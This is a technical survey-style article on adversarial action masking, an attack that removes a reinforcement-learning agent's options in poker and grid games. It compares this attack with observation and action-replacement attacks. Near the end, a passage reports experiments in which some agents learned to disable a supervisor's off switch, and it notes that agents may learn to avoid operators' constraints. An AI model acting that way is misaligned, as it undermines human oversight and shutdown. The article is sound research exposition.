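# Adversarial action masking: attacking a sequential decision-maker by removing its options

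## Sequential decisions and the set of available actions

Adversarial action masking is an attack on a program that makes a series of decisions. The attacker removes some of the program's options at chosen moments but doesn't alter its view of the situation. For example, a poker program facing a bet can normally fold, call or raise. If an attacker controls the software between the program and the card table, they can remove "fold" from the list, so the program has to put more money in even with a hopeless hand. The program still sees its true cards and an accurate record of the betting, and the table carries out whichever action it picks.

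Researchers call such a program an agent, and the agent under attack is the victim. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied the attack under the name adversarial action masking, using agents that play small poker games and agents that move around grids. Most of the ideas behind the attack are older and come from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

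### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

In most real problems, the available actions depend on the state, although many textbook versions use a single set of actions for the whole problem. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library for research on games, uses $A$ for the global list of actions and $A(s)$ for the ones that are legal in state $s$. The attack changes $A(s)$, which is called the available set or legal set. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in each state $s$ it gives a probability to every action in $A(s)$.

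The agent wants a large total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. The value of a state is the expected discounted total from there on. The action value, or Q-value, is the same quantity with the first move fixed:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

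A corridor of three rooms is enough to see how these fit together (it is a cut-down version of an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field). From the bottom room the agent can go down through an exit, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or it can go back up. From the middle room it can go either way. The top room has a ceiling, so its available set holds one action. Nothing else pays anything, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that plays perfectly after its first move has these action values:

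| Room | Available set | Value of going up | Value of going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | down | none | 0.81 |
| Middle | up, down | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | up, down | 0.81 | 1 |

Going up from the middle room looks like a mild mistake. The agent wastes two steps and gets 0.729 instead of 0.9.

A mask is a rule that specifies which available actions the agent keeps at each decision point. Suppose a mask removes only "down" from the middle room. This leaves a forced move there, a point with only one action. An agent that starts at the top goes down, has to go back up, and repeats these moves without ever getting out, so the top and middle rooms both have a value of 0. The figure of 0.729 was correct for the original corridor, but it assumed that the agent could go down when it came back to the middle room.

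The equation that the best possible action values satisfy (the Bellman equation) makes the dependence explicit:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q^*(s',a')$$

The best value an agent can achieve from a state is the maximum over the actions available there. Removing actions can't raise that maximum, so in a decision process like this one, it never helps an agent that already chooses perfectly, though it can help one that chooses badly.

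Actions can also become unavailable without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of closed roads, failed robot actuators and out-of-stock products. In its model, the set of available actions is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the agent sees the set before it chooses. Including the set in the state turns the problem back into an ordinary decision process, but this can multiply the number of states by $2^n$ for $n$ actions, or about a thousand for ten actions. An optimal policy can instead be represented more compactly as a ranking of the actions in each state, a result the paper credits to earlier work by Boutilier and colleagues. The agent then takes the highest-ranked available action. The ranking is optimal for those particular probabilities, so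 an attacker who changes them by choosing which actions to remove may also change the best ranking.

### Hidden information, equilibrium and self-play

Poker adds an opponent and private cards. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. When a player can't see the full state of play, it has to act on its information state, which is everything it knows when it moves. In poker, this is its own cards and the betting so far. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, a player who holds the queen before any betting can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Both situations belong to the same information state, so the policy has to do the same thing, or randomise in the same way, in both. In such games, the mask is usually also a rule over information states.

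A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policy also has the best guaranteed result against any opponent, so researchers treat it as the target.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much an equilibrium depends on which actions are available to each player. When both players have all three moves, the only equilibrium is for each to choose uniformly at random, and the expected payoff is 0. Suppose the first player can no longer play rock.

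If the opponent keeps choosing uniformly, the first player loses nothing, because paper and scissors each still average 0. If the opponent adapts and the first player just splits rock's third of the probability evenly between paper and scissors, the opponent can play scissors every time and win half a point per round. The first player can do better by re-planning, which means choosing a new policy that takes the mask into account. The best policy plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds, which limits the loss to a third of a point per round.

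In self-play, an agent learns by playing against itself or a copy that also learns, so its opponent normally adapts. Programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden. With hidden information, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains, it can instead cycle between strategies and end in a policy that an opponent can easily exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that learns to favour rock teaches its copy to favour paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on.

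### The learning methods

Experiments on the attack use a few standard learning methods. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and, after each step, moves the entry for the action just taken toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network that has one output per action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained this network on random samples of its past play.

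Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without a table of values. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Kujur also trains the attacker this way, with the victim's loss as its reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large changes in a single update. In the best-performing setting in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the training objective gives no further credit for moving an action's probability more than 20% from its value before the update.

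Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) was designed for games with hidden information. An NFSP agent has two networks. One learns a best response to the other players' past behavior, and the other learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, in effect averaging them. The agent plays mostly from the second. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that NFSP came close to equilibrium in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, while DQN stayed highly exploitable, as expected, because it settles on one action per information state and good poker requires some randomness.

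PPO's standing in such games has since risen. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2025 comparison in which well-tuned policy-gradient methods, including PPO, were harder to exploit than NFSP. The tuning mattered because PPO usually gives its bonus for keeping the policy random a weight between 0 and 0.01, while two-player zero-sum games tend to need about 0.05 to 2. Kujur's PPO victim uses 0.01, so it may have been fairly easy to exploit even with all its actions available.

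### Ordinary masks, and the same hook in other hands

Designers routinely use masks. A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so designers usually give it one global list of actions covering every situation in the game, and most of those actions are invalid in any given situation. The global list for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, according to *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020). One kind of entry is buying an item, which is impossible when the player is short of gold. An agent that had to learn by trial which actions are valid would spend nearly all its time on failures.

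The network gives each action a raw score (a logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual remedy is a mask that overwrites the score of every impossible action with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, before the softmax step. In Huang and Ontañón's worked example, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 0.33 each.

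The mask also changes how the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and gets a reward of 1. The update to the four scores is proportional to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without the mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with it. The masked action's score does not change, so the agent learns nothing about that action from the experience. Huang and Ontañón proved that this update is still a correct policy gradient for the policy that includes the mask.

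They then tested masks in a small strategy game where a worker harvests resources, on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. A random choice of which unit to command is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. Agents that trained with a mask averaged 40 points per episode on every map. Agents that were instead penalized for invalid moves did well on the smallest map when the penalty was set right, but never averaged more than 1 point on the three larger maps.

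Another of their tests removed the mask after training. The average fell to about 34 points on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, and the agents began issuing many invalid commands. They still did far better than the penalty agents on the three larger maps, but on the smallest map the best of the penalty agents did better, with 40 points. The drop shows that the agents trained with a mask relied on it for part of their competence. They had never needed to learn which moves were impossible, because the mask had always excluded them.

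The attack alters the same list of legal actions that ordinary masking produces. In OpenSpiel, the learning algorithms work from the legal actions $A(s)$ at each state $s$. Q-learning takes its maximum over $A(s')$ only, and policy-gradient methods set the scores of all other actions to minus infinity. Kujur wrote new versions of the poker games in which every request for the legal actions passes through a mask that can return a shorter list. An ordinary mask reduces the global list $A$ to $A(s)$ by removing moves that would have failed anyway, while the attacker's mask shortens $A(s)$ further by removing moves that would have worked.

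The list of available actions doesn't indicate to the agent which kind of mask produced it. A DQN victim computes a value for every action, including the missing ones, and may well rate a missing one highest, but the code picks only from the list it received.

A mask applied during training also affects the learned values of states where it removes nothing. In the corridor, Q-learning with "down" missing from the middle room would lower the value of the top room from 0.81 toward 0, although the top room's own options are intact. The errors can be worse when a neural network or other approximation replaces the table of values. Chandak and colleagues constructed a two-state example in which every reward is zero, so every action value should be zero. When they restricted the maximum to the available actions and repeated one particular transition, the learner's estimate diverged to minus infinity.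 When they took the maximum over all actions, the estimate settled at an incorrect value of −4.

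## What counts as removing an action

Kujur defines the attack as a rule over the victim's information states. Let $A(h)$ be the set of legal actions in information state $h$. For each $h$, the attacker picks a set $\mathcal{M}(h)$ of actions that the victim keeps, subject to

$$\mathcal{M}(h) \subseteq A(h), \qquad |\mathcal{M}(h)| \ge 1, \qquad \big|\{h : \mathcal{M}(h) \neq A(h)\}\big| \le k$$

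The attacker can only remove actions, must leave at least one, and can remove them in at most $k$ information states, where $k$ is the budget. In games with no hidden information, such as Kujur's grid games, ordinary states take the place of information states.

Kuhn poker is small enough that we can count the possible masks. The player who moves first has six information states, because it can hold a jack, queen or king and can be either opening or answering a bet. In each state it can pass or bet. When it is answering a bet, passing means folding and betting means calling. A mask can leave both actions, only "pass" or only "bet" in each state, so there are $3^6 = 729$ masks, including the one that removes nothing. A budget of one allows 13 of these, and a budget of two allows 73.

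Each masked information state uses one unit of the budget, however often it comes up. For example, the opening move with a jack occurs in a third of all hands. Answering a bet with a jack is rarer, because the victim must first pass and the opponent must then bet, but masking it uses the same amount of the budget.

Under Kujur's definition, the mask also depends only on things the victim already knows, so a missing option carries no information about hidden cards. If an attacker could see both hands and removed "fold" only when the opponent held the king, the victim could work out the opponent's card from the missing option.

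### Variations on the definition

As written, the definition counts cutting a list down to one action the same as removing a single entry. If the victim re-plans perfectly, shortening a list further can never help it, so the attacker does at least as well by leaving only one action in every masked state. Kujur's experiments mostly use a milder attack that removes exactly one action from each masked state. This still forces the move in Kuhn poker, but the victim usually keeps some choice in Leduc poker, which has three actions, and in the grid games, which have four or five. The results for Leduc poker and the grid games therefore concern a weaker attacker than the definition allows.

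Kujur's mask is also fixed, so the same actions are missing whenever play returns to an information state. The exception is while the attacker is still learning, when it revises the mask after every 500 hands or episodes. A fixed mask turns the game into a smaller one that the victim could in principle learn like any other. If the attacker instead chooses again at every visit, there may be no single smaller game to learn.

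The harm also depends on when the mask appears. In Leduc poker, Kujur found that a Q-learning victim averaged +0.05 per hand with no mask, −0.58 when the mask appeared only at evaluation, and −2.65 when the victim went on training under the mask. The extra training made the loss worse, although it gave the victim a chance to adapt a policy that assumed the full list of actions. Against an opponent that never changed, a victim that learned perfectly couldn't do worse by training longer under the same mask, since it could always keep its old policy. The extra loss probably comes from imperfect learning or from the opponent, which in self-play also learns and can exploit the victim's missing options.

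Kujur's victim sees the shortened list when it has to choose, but it doesn't know that an attacker exists or which options will be missing later. An example in *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) shows how much such knowledge can help. An agent has to travel from A to C. A safe road carries a penalty of 2. Another road carries no penalty but leads only to a midpoint B, where the road on to C is open at each step with some probability, say one half. Each step spent waiting at B adds a penalty of 1.

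- If the agent knows in advance when the stretch will be open, it takes the free road whenever it would wait at most one step, and otherwise takes the safe road. Half the time it pays nothing, a quarter of the time it pays 1, and a quarter of the time it pays 2. The average is 0.75.
- If it finds out only at B whether the stretch is open at that moment, it waits one step on average, which costs 1.
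- If it never finds out, it has to try the stretch blindly. A controller turns each failed attempt into a forced wait that costs 2, so the free road costs 2 on average, the same as the safe one. (Strictly, this is action replacement, because the agent can still choose the closed stretch.)

The stretch is open equally often in all three cases.

### How a trained agent responds to a missing option

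A poker agent faces a bet with a weak hand. It estimates that folding is worth −1, calling −1.4 and raising −3. If it always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it folds. Removing "fold" from its list of actions makes it call instead, which it estimates is worth 0.4 less.

Kujur's DQN victim chooses this way, and it also draws its random exploratory moves from the shortened list. But its estimate for the second-best action may be poor. An agent that has nearly always folded in this spot has called mainly while exploring, so it has little experience of what happens after a call.

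With a softmax policy, the mask rescales the remaining probabilities. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write the resulting policy as

$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b \in A'(s)} \pi(b|s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A'(s)$$

where $A'(s)$ is the set of actions still available. Suppose the poker agent would have folded with probability 0.90, called with 0.07 and raised with 0.03. Without "fold", it calls with probability 0.7 and raises with probability 0.3. Raising was an occasional mistake and is now almost a third of its play. With the same estimated values as before, its expected result falls from about −1.09 to −1.88, a loss of 0.79, or nearly twice what the value-maximiser loses. (This ignores any benefit from being unpredictable, which matters in poker.)

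The rescaling keeps the 7:3 ratio between calling and raising, but training may have done little to correct that ratio while both actions were rare. The formula also divides by zero if the policy gives the missing action a probability of exactly 1. A softmax policy avoids this because it gives every action a nonzero probability.

Neither agent has re-planned. Each has applied its old policy to a shorter list, like the rock-paper-scissors player who split rock's share evenly and became easier to beat. Re-planning requires learning, and for a Q-learner the result depends on a detail of the update rule. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learner moves its table entry for the action it took part of the way toward a target:

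$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

The maximum can run over all actions or only over those available in $s'$ on that visit. The second version is called SAS-Q-learning, for "stochastic action sets".

In the three-room corridor with "down" missing from the middle room, SAS-Q-learning correctly lowers the top room's value toward 0. If the maximum instead runs over all actions, the top room's update still uses the value of going down from the middle room. The agent can never try that action, so its value stays at the old 0.9 and the top room's value stays at 0.81. These values still predict that the agent will soon get out, however long it walks back and forth.

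Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning with the maximum over all actions converges to the values that would be correct without interference, even when something modifies the agent's actions during training. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which can hold under occasional interruptions but not when an action is permanently missing. The table entry for that action then keeps the value it had when the removal began. If the mask is present from the start and every entry begins at 1, a common way to encourage exploration, the learned value of the top room settles at 0.9, which is higher than the room's true value even without a mask.

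Langlois and Everitt think it can be desirable for an agent to ignore such interventions, because it then doesn't learn to get around a supervisor's constraints. The same behavior handicaps the victim of an attack, which never learns to avoid states where its options disappear. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates toward the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. The agent learns to anticipate future constraints if this is the action it actually took under the constraint, but ignores them if the update samples an action from the unconstrained policy.

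Kujur says that the DQN victim chooses from the shortened list but not which actions the maximum in its update covers. This affects how to read the results after long training under a mask, because a victim that takes the maximum over all actions may be relying on outdated values.

### Random and chosen unavailability

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of randomly available actions that Chandak and colleagues later used. One of its motivating cases is online advertising, where the ads eligible for the same search can change as campaigns expire or run low on budget.

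Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and both actions give a reward of 0.5. From the second, it can return by "down", which gives no reward, or by "up", which gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability $p$. An agent that plans as if "up" were always available keeps going to the second state and averages $(0.5 + p)/2$ per step. If $p$ is 0.2, that average is 0.35, less than the 0.5 it would get by staying in the first state. Whenever $p$ is below 0.5, accounting for the possible loss of "up" changes the best choice in the first state from going to staying, even though both actions there are always available.

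Because "up" is sometimes available, a Q-learner that takes the maximum over all actions can keep trying it and learns the policy that ignores the risk. SAS-Q-learning converges to the right values if it uses a table of values and explores enough. Boutilier and colleagues also computed routes on a San Francisco Bay Area road map that included an unreliable bridge. The less often the bridge was open, the more redundancy the best policy had.

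When the mask is random, the available set has to become part of the state because the right choice can depend on it. In the second state, the right choice is "up" if it is available and "down" if it isn't. A policy that sees only "second state" can't express this, so the model needs one state for "second state, both actions available" and another for "second state, only down". The first state then leads to these with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A fixed mask doesn't need this, because the original state already determines which actions are missing.

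When the sets are independent random draws, the current set doesn't affect the value of an action once the agent has taken it, so a simple ranking of the actions is enough. An attacker can break that independence, for example if it can remove "up" only once. After the removal, the victim can safely go back and forth for an average of 0.75 per step, but before it, going is risky. The best action in the first state now depends on whether the attacker has used its removal, so the state has to include that.

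Past frequencies are also a poor guide to what an attacker will do. The attacker could leave "up" in place for a thousand visits, until the victim has learned to rely on it, and then remove it permanently. If the victim keeps going to the second state, its average reward is 0.25 per step, half of what it would get by staying.

Correlated removals can make learning extremely slow. Drago and colleagues constructed a problem in which each action the agent uses disappears from its list of available actions. Once the agent has used half of its actions, one of the many possible remaining combinations gives a slightly better chance of reaching a reward, and the agent has to find out which. With 20 actions there are 184,756 combinations. They proved that in the worst case, the reward lost while learning grows exponentially with the number of actions. When availability is independent from step to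 step, the main term in that loss is about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

An adversary's choice of action sets does not by itself make learning this hard. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies sets that an adversary picks before each episode and reveals to the agent in full. The agent can then plan around the missing actions, and it can reuse what it learns about the environment in later episodes. The paper's bound on regret (the reward lost while learning) is nearly the same for adversarial sets as for random ones, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of possible masks.

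That bound is on regret, the shortfall from the best possible play *under the mask*. In the masked corridor, the best possible result from the top room is 0, so an agent that gets 0 there has no regret, even though the mask has lowered its result by 0.81. A victim can therefore learn to play perfectly under a mask and still suffer most of the harm the attacker intended.

### Borderline cases

An attacker can also make an action useless without deleting it from the list. Suppose "down" in the middle room is still listed but does nothing when the agent chooses it. This is action replacement, with "do nothing" as the replacement. It isn't removal under Kujur's definition, because the available set hasn't changed. The trained agent goes up if "down" is removed, but if "down" is listed and does nothing, the agent keeps choosing it because its state never changes. Which response is worse depends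 on whether the next-best action does more harm than a wasted turn.

An agent can also try a dead action and see it fail, which it can't do with a removed action. This can help, since the agent may learn to stop choosing the dead action. But *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how a network that learns from failed actions in the states it visits can also suppress those actions in unvisited states where they would have worked, because it uses shared features to represent different states.

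Attaching a large penalty to an action comes closer to removing it. If going down from the middle room carries a penalty $c$, the room is worth $0.9 - c$ as long as that is positive. At a penalty of 0.9 or more, the agent does no better by going down than by staying inside, and the room is worth 0, as it is under the mask. So for a victim that knows the penalty and always chooses the best action, a large enough penalty is equivalent to removal.

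Penalizing an action heavily is not equivalent to removing it if the victim explores. Kujur's tabular Q-learners make a random move 15% of the time. With two actions available, such an agent would pick the penalized one by accident on about 7.5% of visits, so a penalty of 100 would reduce its reward by an average of 7.5 per visit. It could never pick a removed action by accident. Penalties can also discourage behavior they don't target. In the resource-harvesting game of Huang and Ontañón, the penalty that worked best on the smallest map was 0.01 per invalid move. Agents penalized 1 per invalid move stopped making the invalid moves the researchers counted, but they also averaged 0 points.

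Charging a fee for an action also differs mathematically from removing it. Boutilier and colleagues note that an earlier method for planning routes with changing road costs works only if every cost is finite, and doesn't easily extend to unavailable roads. It makes sense to treat a fee as an attack on rewards, even when it has the same effect as a mask.

The definition is less clear about an action that still exists but is hidden from the agent. Kujur's software changes the list of legal actions that the victim receives, but the rules of poker still allow a fold. If the victim can only choose from the list, hiding an action has the same effect as removing it. The effects can differ if the victim can look for unlisted options, as a language-model agent might search for a tool left off its list.

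Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, model this by separating the actions an agent can perform from the ones it is aware of. They add a special "explore" action, which may reveal a new option. If exploration is too unlikely to succeed, the agent may never learn to play nearly optimally. If success is somewhat more likely, the agent can learn to, but it may take exponential time, and if success is likely enough, it takes polynomial time. The chance of success can also rise or fall as the search continues. It rises as someone looking for the power button on a new phone rules out spots, but it may fall for someone looking for a proof, as they come to suspect that none exists.

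Exploring only makes sense for an agent that allows for the possibility that actions are missing. Kujur's victim does not, and it has no "explore" action, so hiding an action from it amounts to removing that action. In practice, an action counts as removed if the victim cannot select it, even if the environment would have accepted it.

A shutdown is an extreme case of removing actions. If "do nothing" is a legal action, a mask that leaves only this action satisfies the definition, and the shutdown is a series of forced moves. Such a mask is possible in principle in Kujur's competitive grid game, which has a "stay" action, although Kujur's attacker removes only one of the five actions. Poker has no equivalent because a player has to act. The list of actions is never allowed to be empty. If a removal would empty it, Kujur's software restores the original list. Boutilier and colleagues also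 assume that some action is always available, and only briefly mention a version in which the process ends when none is.

Ending the process is different from forcing the agent to stand still. A frozen agent in the grid game can still lose, because the predator keeps moving, whereas an agent whose episode has ended collects no further rewards or penalties. If a permanent shutdown can begin at any moment, the state must also include whether it has begun.

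Langlois and Everitt tested how agents learn to respond to such a threat. In a small grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that ignores constraints learned to leave the switch alone. The version of Sarsa that anticipates constraints learned to disable it, as did an evolutionary method that searched for the policy that earned the most reward. The definition of a mask doesn't depend on who imposes it or why, so an agent that learns to avoid an attacker's forced moves may also learn to avoid its operator's.

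## How removal differs from falsified observations and replaced actions

Most research on attacks against trained agents is about falsifying what the agent observes. A smaller body of work is about attackers who let the agent choose an action and then replace it. Removal happens between observation and choice, when the agent receives its list of available actions.

### Observation attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported the first tests of this kind on trained game-playing agents. The agents had learned four Atari games from the screen image. The researchers worked out how each pixel affected how strongly the network favored its top-ranked action, then shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that weakened this preference. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the game score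 by half or more. That shift is too small to register in an ordinary 8-bit image, so no human viewer could notice it. Another version changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

Attacking each frame separately ignores that some moments matter more than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, showed that planning a whole attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision process. In each true state $s$, the attacker picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The victim acts on $\nu(s)$, the environment responds from $s$, and the attacker's reward is whatever the victim loses. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore train the attacker, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned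 Optimal Adversary* (2021).

In a video game, though, each of the attacker's "actions" is a whole image, and there are too many possible images to try. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the attack into two steps. A learned "director" decides which way to push the victim's behavior, and an "actor" computes a false image that pushes it that way.

Work from 2026 mostly refines this approach or applies it to new kinds of victims. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes each false observation depend on the earlier ones, and its attack did about 3% better than an existing one that also plans ahead. *WMAttack* (2026) covers agents that learn a model of their world, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers teams in which the attacker can falsify only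 some members' observations.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defenses on a simulated lunar lander and a highway driving task, and found that some common defenses did more damage than the attacks. Every attack in its software library alters an observation, and every defense takes in an observation and returns a cleaned-up one. If an attacker removed an action instead, the observation would already be correct, so these defenses would have nothing to fix.

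Falsified observations leave the environment itself unchanged, so any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Removing actions can cause a loss even when the agent chooses the best action still available.

### Action replacement

An attacker who replaces actions waits for the victim to choose an action, then makes the environment carry out a different one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two versions with robots in mind. In one, an adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and chooses the action, which is like giving the robot a sudden push. In the other, the robot always performs a blend of its own choice $a$ and the adversary's choice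 $\bar{a}$, given by $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$. This is more like a constant force, such as unexpected extra weight.

When the adversary only occasionally replaces the agent's action, the agent always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. The action that takes effect is either entirely the agent's or entirely the adversary's, so the adversary's most harmful action doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. If the adversary's action is instead blended with the agent's, the harm depends on the combination, and the optimal policy may have to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors.

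In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the adversary add a bounded change to the agent's action. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how well the current policy performs against the worst such change and improving the policy against it. They proved that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy for the attacked problem.

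The damage from replacing actions depends on how often the attacker can do it. In the three-room corridor, suppose an attacker acts only in the middle room and turns "down" into "up" with probability $\alpha$. The top room is worth 0.81 with no attack, 0.79 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.68 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is worth 0, the same as when the attacker removes "down".

Tessler and colleagues also proved that the takeover model is a special case of the robust Markov decision process, an older model in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities and rewards from a given set. For example, if an adversary changes every "down" to "up", the victim gets the same results as in a building where "down" leads up.

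### Which changed policies each attack can produce

Sun and colleagues point out that attacks on observations and attacks on actions both amount to changing the victim's policy, provided that the policy is fixed. If the attacker shows $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$, the victim behaves as though it had the policy

$$\pi_\nu(a|s) = \pi(a|\nu(s))$$

Replacement fits the same description. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) models it as an adversary choosing the executed policy from a set centered on the intended one. Removal also fits, because a softmax victim that loses an action behaves as if it were following its original policy rescaled over the remaining actions.

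This gives a common scale for comparing the attacks. Take the poker agent from the previous section, which faces a bet with a weak hand and usually folds. Folding is worth −1, calling −1.4 and raising −3. Suppose that with a strong hand it would usually raise.

| Attack | Fold | Call | Raise | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −1.09 |
| Weak hand shown as a strong one | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | −2.67 |
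| "Fold" removed | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −1.88 |
| Takeover 10% of the time, always raising | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.13 | −1.28 |
| Everything replaced by "raise" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| "Fold" and "call" both removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

An observation attack can only make the victim act as it already would on some other observation. Here, making the weak hand look strong does more damage than removing "fold", because the victim plays strong hands aggressively. If the attacker could only make the hand look like another weak hand that the victim would also fold, the attack would have almost no effect. In the corridor, an observation attack has no effect on a perfectly trained agent, because "down" is the best action in every room and the agent chooses it whichever room it thinks it is in.

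Removal can produce behavior that the victim's original policy doesn't show in any state, but only in a limited number of ways. The three actions at this decision point have seven non-empty subsets, so the attacker can choose from seven policies, including the original. Some of these don't help the attacker. Removing "call" or "raise" instead of "fold" slightly improves the victim's result, because the victim then folds more often.

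For controlling a fixed victim's behavior, unlimited replacement is at least as powerful as removal, because an attacker who can replace any action with any other can produce every possible policy. For example, instead of removing "fold", the attacker can turn each fold into a call 70% of the time and a raise 30% of the time.

At its worst, replacing actions is no more harmful than removing them if removal can leave the agent a single action in every state. In a fixed environment, some deterministic policy is as bad as any policy can be, for the same reason that some deterministic policy is optimal, and an attacker can produce any deterministic policy by forcing every move. Replacement can do more harm when removal has tighter limits, such as Kujur's usual one action per masked state. Under that limit, a poker agent that always picks its highest-rated available action calls when "fold" is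 removed, for −1.4, while a replacement attacker could make it raise, for −3.

The comparison assumes that the victim has stopped learning. Two attacks can produce identical behavior today and still teach the victim different lessons.

### Perception, knowledge and re-planning

Three questions separate the attacks more sharply than the amount of damage does.

| | Falsified observation | Replaced action | Removed action |
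|---|---|---|---|
| Would perfect perception prevent the harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the victim still know its true situation? | No | Yes, though perhaps not which action took effect | Yes, though not which options will be missing later |
| Could re-planning recover the loss? | Sometimes fully, sometimes not at all | Only if some of its choices still take effect | Only if it can avoid or compensate for the gaps |

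If the victim always saw the true state, whatever the attacker did, observation attacks would fail. Perfect perception would not help an agent in the middle room of the corridor with "down" missing, because that agent already knows where it is. Better sensors, cross-checks between sensors and input filters are therefore natural defenses against false observations, but they don't help when options are actually missing.

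A replacement victim knows its situation when it chooses, but its record of its own actions may be wrong. If it chooses "bet" and the table receives "pass", it may attribute the result of passing to betting. A removal victim knows which action it took, but it may misjudge a future state by valuing it as though all its actions will be available when it gets there.

Re-planning recovers nothing in the corridor, whether the attacker removes "down" from the middle room or always turns it into "up", because there is no other way out. But in the two-state example from the previous section, if the attacker permanently removes "up", an agent that re-plans stays put and recovers half of the 0.5 per step that it lost. The same is true if "up" stays on the list but always acts as "down".

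### When no policy is best

False observations also create another problem for re-planning. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy, meaning a single policy that does best from every starting state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an attacker falsifies observations.

The example has three states and two actions. In state 1, action 2 gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action 1 gives no reward and leaves the agent there. In states 2 and 3, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent within those two states, while action 2 gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

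An agent that sees its true state gets 100 from every state by taking action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the others. Under attack, the same policy gets 0, because the attacker shows it state 2 when it is in state 1 and state 1 when it is in any other state, so it always picks the wrong action. An agent that ignores what it sees and chooses its action by coin flip gets 50 from every state, and the attacker can't affect it. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 0 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3.

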